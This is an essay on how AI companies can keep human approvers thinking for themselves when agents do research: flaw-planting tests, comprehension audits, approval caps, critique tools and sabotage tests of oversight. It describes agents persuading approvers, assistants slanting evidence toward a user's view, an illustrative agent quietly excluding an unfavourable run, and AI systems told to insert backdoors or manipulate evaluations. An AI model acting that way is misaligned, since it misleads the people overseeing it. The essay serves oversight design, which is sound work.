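Foreign competitors are a harder problem, since an American law could slow American companies until Chinese ones overtook them. Whether that matters depends on how long companies would need to slow down for safety. If a few months are enough, the United States might be able to delay that long and still be ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he wants an immediate pause followed by an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because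 authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he too wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to align very capable AI, which more evidence about competition won't settle.

An international agreement would need a way to detect cheating. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the kind of slowdown Anthropic has in mind as an extremely complex form of arms control. Anthropic says it would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips have many other uses, and a developer that secretly continued while others stopped could take the lead. The inspections and trust needed for earlier arms treaties also took decades to develop.

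The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a slowdown, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company should not be the only judge of whether it has met its own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On November 2, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for doubled progress. Four days later, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had probably passed it.

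Inspectors with access to companies' usage logs could establish which model did which work during a waiting period and how much computing went to research. They would find it much harder to establish whether the person who approved a training run had formed their own opinion. A first agreement between companies would therefore probably have to cover the length of waiting periods and the amount of computing used for research, and leave the quality of human judgment to each company.

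## Ways of working that keep human judgment real

Even if companies agreed on waiting periods and limits on computing, each would still have to make sure that its own approvers think for themselves. Approvers may not look at the work, may look without being able to tell whether it is sound, or may let the agent persuade them. Researchers have proposed practices to counter each failure, but none prevents all three, and most have had little or no testing inside AI research.

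### Recording a view before the agent gives its own

Approvers can protect themselves against persuasion by writing down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. For the web-page filter, a research lead would get the question, the benchmark scores and a few dozen of the forum threads, then write "adopt", "reject" or "run it again" with a sentence or two of reasons before opening the agent's memo.

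IT之家 reports that the researchers who ran the deference trial similarly want agents either to ask for the user's position first or to present the strongest arguments on both sides. The trial tested neither approach, and Herdagdelen and colleagues found that even people who had already taken a side usually switched when the agent disagreed. People may hold to a view more firmly if they write it down than if they say it in passing, but many would probably still switch.

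The record is still useful because it shows how often leads switch. Suppose an agent disagrees with a lead 20 times in a year and the lead switches 12 times. People in the trial switched about 7% of the time even when the agent agreed with them, which would explain one or two of the 12. The agent probably decided the other 11 or so. Some of those switches may be improvements, which a colleague could judge by reading both sets of reasons without knowing which came from the agent.

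The agent should not see the lead's view before it writes its own. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) warns that AI assistants can adopt a user's way of seeing a question and play down inconvenient evidence. An agent that knew the lead liked the filter might favour it in the memo, and the lead would mistake the agreement for independent support.

Senior people need this protection as much as beginners. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled caught fewer of the difficult cancers when they used detection software.

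Having the agent argue both sides takes less of the approver's time, but the agent still chooses the two sides. When one option is plainly worse, a page of good arguments for it will mislead the approver more than it helps.

Neither method reveals choices the approver doesn't know the agent made, such as dropping a few odd data points. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises two studies of interfaces that list such choices, one from the University of Washington and one from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. In both, people deferred less and considered more alternatives, but needed more time or mental effort. The DeepMind team had first interviewed 12 people who use agents. Ten said they watched their agents to catch errors, and 11 drifted to other work while the agent ran.

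Neither study tested coding agents or decisions with real consequences, so the method remains untested in AI research. Pipeline Mag also points out that a company that judges its tools by speed and ease of use would drop the list, because the list works by slowing people down.

### Planting flaws and counting who notices

A company can check whether its approvers examine proposals and can tell good work from bad by putting faulty proposals among the real ones and counting how many they reject. Pistillo and colleagues propose two such measures. For review, testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' activity, and the company would report the share that got past both its AI monitors and its human reviewers. For authorization, the company would report how many flawed proposals people overrode in decisions it reserves for humans.

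American regulators already require such tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fictitious weapons into airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

AI companies have started to test their monitors in this way. Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in real records of agents' work to see what automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI missed. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who act on what those monitors flag.

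That omission could hide a large part of the problem. Suppose monitors flag 80 of 100 planted flaws and human reviewers wrongly dismiss 30 of those 80. Half of the flaws then get through, although a test of the monitors alone would have shown an 80% success rate.

The count of rejected flaws can also mislead, because an approver who refuses everything catches every flaw. The company therefore also has to count how many good proposals each approver turns down. Samples are usually small, too. If a lead rejects three of five planted flawed proposals in a year, the lead's true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. With 24 rejected out of 40, the range narrows to between 43% and 75%, but few people review enough important proposals for a company to plant 40 flawed ones among them. The company would have to pool results from many approvers, which would show how well the process works overall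 but wouldn't identify the weak approvers.

Approvers who suspect they are being tested check more carefully than usual, so the results probably overstate how well they normally catch flaws. Testers also have to keep a sealed list of the flaws they planted and withdraw each one as soon as someone approves it, before it can reach a real training run.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that training people to distrust AI isn't enough. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each then worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. Physicians whose AI was always accurate scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose AI was wrong in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the bad advice affected only those three cases, scores on them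 fell by about 23 points. Everyone took the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped, but it clearly didn't fully protect the physicians from bad advice.

### Examining people on their own work

The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. The auditors, ideally from outside the company, follow its research and choose "contributions" to examine. A contribution is any work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset or the conclusion of an experiment, and it may consist of hundreds of agent runs. The auditors pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team merging three times as much code while writing fewer review comments. They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting with too little notice for anyone to cram.

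The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts up to about 90 minutes. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or compose answers. At least one person must know the answer for each important aspect. The standard is high for the design, the behaviour of the code and how the team made its decisions, and somewhat lower for the findings. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field understands.

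Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional team whose program trains many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early. The team lead says the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that it actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished version could win. Nobody in the room knows whether that has happened. The team fails, although someone had reviewed every change to the code and the tests had passed.

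The audit has three grades: pass, conditional pass and fail. A pass may come with optional advice, and a conditional pass comes with a deadline for closing a gap in a less critical area. If the team fails or doesn't turn up in time, the company must halt the release of everything that depends on the contribution, including use by its own staff, until the team can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board. The company may not discipline individuals for what the audit finds, since people who fear punishment would hide what they don't know.

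The number of audits a company needs depends on how common failures are. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, one randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives about a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99). If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance (1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.99).

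| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that failures are independent and that the auditors recognise every one. If they recognise only half, a 25% failure rate looks like 12.5% to them, and they need 35 audits instead of 17. A clean record is also limited evidence, because a company in which 16% of contributions would fail still has about a 5% chance of passing 17 audits in a row.

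Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would occupy two auditors full-time for three months. The auditors would spend about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. At that rate, 90 audits would take the same two auditors most of a year. A company that spends billions on computing could easily pay for this, but it might have trouble finding auditors who know enough about its methods and don't depend on it for their income.

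No company has yet tried comprehension audits. A pilot could show whether two auditors give the same grade and how long the work takes. But if the auditors found few gaps in understanding, nobody would know whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy. To check the questions, the auditors could also examine a few people who had read only a summary of the project. If those people passed, the questions would be too easy.

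The audit is also deliberately narrow. In a second fictional case, an engineer gets an odd benchmark result, reruns the test, reports only the second run and can't justify leaving out the first. The engineer still passes because the audit doesn't treat an error of scientific judgment as a failure to understand. That rule gives people less reason to hide mistakes, but it means a team could pass if it understood its work thoroughly but judged it badly, or if it had simply absorbed the agent's reasons and could explain them well.

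### Fewer decisions, with time for each

A lead who has 20 hours a week for approvals and receives 40 proposals can spend half an hour on each. If a proper review takes four hours, the lead has time for only five. A company could therefore cap the number of proposals one person may approve, and have the rest wait or go to another qualified approver.

A cap does not help by itself. Suppose half an hour's reading catches 10% of serious flaws and four hours' reading catches 60%. Skimming all 40 proposals catches 10% of the flaws. Reading five at random and letting the other 35 through catches

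5/40 × 60% = 7.5%,

which is slightly worse. If the company can identify five proposals that contain half of all the serious flaws, careful reading catches 30%. The cap is worthwhile only if the company chooses well which decisions should reach a person, or holds back everything that nobody has read.

One way to choose what people review is to combine small decisions into larger ones. An approver could judge a new training recipe as a whole instead of approving 12 adjustments to it over several weeks. The team could train one model with all 12 and one with none, which would reveal harm that no single adjustment causes. But a large package is harder to refuse, and the approver can miss one bad adjustment among 11 good ones. The approver needs to be able to reject single adjustments, and the package has to be small enough to read in the time available.

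A cap is hardest to keep in urgent cases. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in that a reviewer who gets an alert should either dismiss it as a false alarm or pause the agent within 30 minutes. That may be too little time to understand what the agent has been doing, but it is enough to pause it. If nobody blames reviewers for the lost time, they can pause the agent quickly and then investigate carefully.

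The main drawback of capping approvals per person is delay, or the salaries of more approvers, and teams in a hurry will be tempted to describe large changes as small ones. To check whether a cap gives people more time, a company could use a measure from Chan and colleagues, software that records how researchers divide their day, including the hours they spend reviewing AI output. Staff may object to software monitoring their screens, and it can't distinguish thinking hard about a file from just having it open. Such caps appear to be untested in AI research, so the best number of approvals per person is unknown.

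### AI help for the reviewer

Summaries, critiques and debates between models are meant to help approvers who can't tell whether work is sound by looking at it. A summary condenses thousands of lines of logs into a page. A critique lists the faults one model finds in another model's work. Chan and colleagues compare such tools to high-level programming languages, which let people write far more complex software than they could in machine code and still get roughly what they intended.

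The comparison holds only if the tool is neutral. A compiler, which translates a high-level language for the machine, doesn't change what the software is supposed to do. But a model that summarises an experiment selects which results to report, and if it leaves out the half-point loss on general knowledge, the approver has no reason to ask about it. In the study by Shi, Christ and colleagues, people with an AI's help corrected far fewer of the AI's errors than people without it.

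Explaining an AI's predictions doesn't reliably protect people from its errors either. Bihorac describes a 2023 study in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used recovered little of the loss.

A critique is probably safer than a summary with a recommendation, because an approver can check each alleged fault against the original work. An invented fault wastes some of the approver's time, and a missed one leaves them no worse off than without the critique, unless a short list of faults makes them stop looking. A critic from another developer may catch faults the agent misses, though models from different companies share many errors. Debate also ensures that one side argues against the proposal,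 but two copies of one model may both overlook the same objection.

A company can measure the slant of its own tools. It could give a summariser records with a known flaw and see whether the flaw appears in the summary, or have two models summarise the same records and have a person check the records wherever the summaries differ. A person who reads a few records in full each week would also see what the summaries tend to leave out.

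Experiments with critiques and debate have made progress in limited settings. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses such methods in production. The methods are therefore untested on decisions such as adopting a new dataset.

### Planned sabotage and flaws that got through

Chan and colleagues propose two measures that check a company's oversight as a whole. The first is a planned test in which the company tells an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate evaluation results. The company then counts how many attempts its usual oversight catches, overall and for each type of task. The test has to run in a closed copy of the company's research environment so that it does no real damage.

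Building that copy is expensive, and Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of the test as low to moderate. The test would show whether the company could catch sabotage, but not how often its agents would attempt it. Bodkin and colleagues add that the test, as described, mainly evaluates automated oversight and reveals little about what the people involved understand. A company could change that by recording whether an automated monitor or a person caught each attempt.

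For the second measure, the company takes a random sample of agents' ordinary past work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how they monitored training runs. For each item, it records whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found, when, and how serious they were. A rise in serious defects found only after review would suggest that oversight is falling behind.

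If 4% of reviewed items turn out to have defects and only 2% of unreviewed ones do, review has not necessarily done harm, because people probably chose the riskier items to review. The company could find out what effect review has by choosing at random which items get an extra one. Defects are also harder to define in an analysis than in code, since two good researchers may disagree about whether a conclusion claims more than the evidence supports.

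Defects that nobody has found are missing from the count altogether. Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they failed to catch, and a company could borrow it. If one reviewer finds 12 defects in a set of work, another finds 10 without seeing the first one's list, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The two reviewers found 16 defects between them, so about four remain. This estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same kinds of defect, which is likely for subtle ones.

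A survey takes less work than either measure. Chan and colleagues propose asking researchers to report how AI contributed to each major decision, with options such as "AI made recommendations that were adopted without significant modification". They warn that people may have reason to understate AI's role. In the deference trial, few participants mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, which is another reason for caution. A written record of the approver's first view would be better evidence than their memory of it.

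Chan and colleagues offer their measures as proposals. Researchers have run related sabotage tests in artificial settings, but these may not reflect how companies work. The reviews of past defects would still need a system for labelling what AI produced. These reviews find failures only afterwards, so they are more useful for choosing future safeguards than for stopping a bad decision as it is being made.

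### One change to a training recipe

A training recipe is the plan for a training run, including which data the model sees, in what order and with what settings. Suppose a six-person team's agent proposes changing the recipe to save the best-written text for the last tenth of training instead of mixing it in throughout. In a memo, the agent reports that three small models trained this way gained 1.2, 1.4 and 1.1 points on a reasoning benchmark, and it recommends the change for the next main run.

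The team considers at most one recipe change a month. Before reading the memo, the lead sees the question and the scores and writes: "I would probably adopt this, but I'm worried that the best-written text is nearly all English. I would reject it if scores in other languages drop by more than half a point." The agent has not tested other languages, so the lead already knows to ask for those tests.

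The memo comes with a list of choices that the agent made without asking. One entry says that it excluded a fourth training run as unstable. The lead opens the log and finds that this run did finish, 2.5 points worse than the old recipe. The average gain with and without it is

without the fourth run: (1.2 + 1.4 + 1.1) / 3 ≈ 1.2 points

with the fourth run: (1.2 + 1.4 + 1.1 − 2.5) / 4 = 0.3 points.

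The team has told a model from another developer to look only for objections. It writes that instability often gets worse in larger models, and the lead doesn't know whether that applies here. A colleague then questions the lead for half an hour without AI, and the lead can't explain what made the fourth run unstable. They decide to repeat the experiment with more runs and a test in other languages, and to keep the old recipe for now.

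The table gives rough guesses at what this would cost the team.

| Step | Staff time per decision | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| The lead records a view first | 1 hour | Untested in AI research |
| The lead checks the agent's unrequested choices against the logs | 3 hours | Untested with coding agents |
| Another developer's model lists objections | 30 minutes | Experiments only |
| A colleague questions the lead without AI | 1 hour for the two together | Untested |
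| The team plants one flawed proposal a quarter | 2 hours, averaged over three decisions | No published test of companies' own reviewers |
| The team logs defects that surface later | 30 minutes | Proposed only |

The total is eight hours a month, less than 1% of six people's working time. If the team could keep only two of the steps, the first two would be a sensible choice because they revealed the missing language test and the missing run. The cap of one change a month takes no staff time, though it may delay a good idea by a few weeks.

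A team this size cannot afford a full comprehension audit every month, since each one takes about 45 hours of an outside auditor's time. It also cannot afford a closed copy of its research environment for sabotage tests. The half-hour of questions is a weak substitute, because a colleague may be reluctant to press the lead and has no power to halt anything.

Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and its parts could undermine each other. A lead who knows that another model will list objections may read the logs less carefully. The planted flaws could reveal this, but one a quarter gives a team only four results a year, too few to measure the effect. Ten teams that shared their flawed proposals and pooled the results would have 40 results a year.
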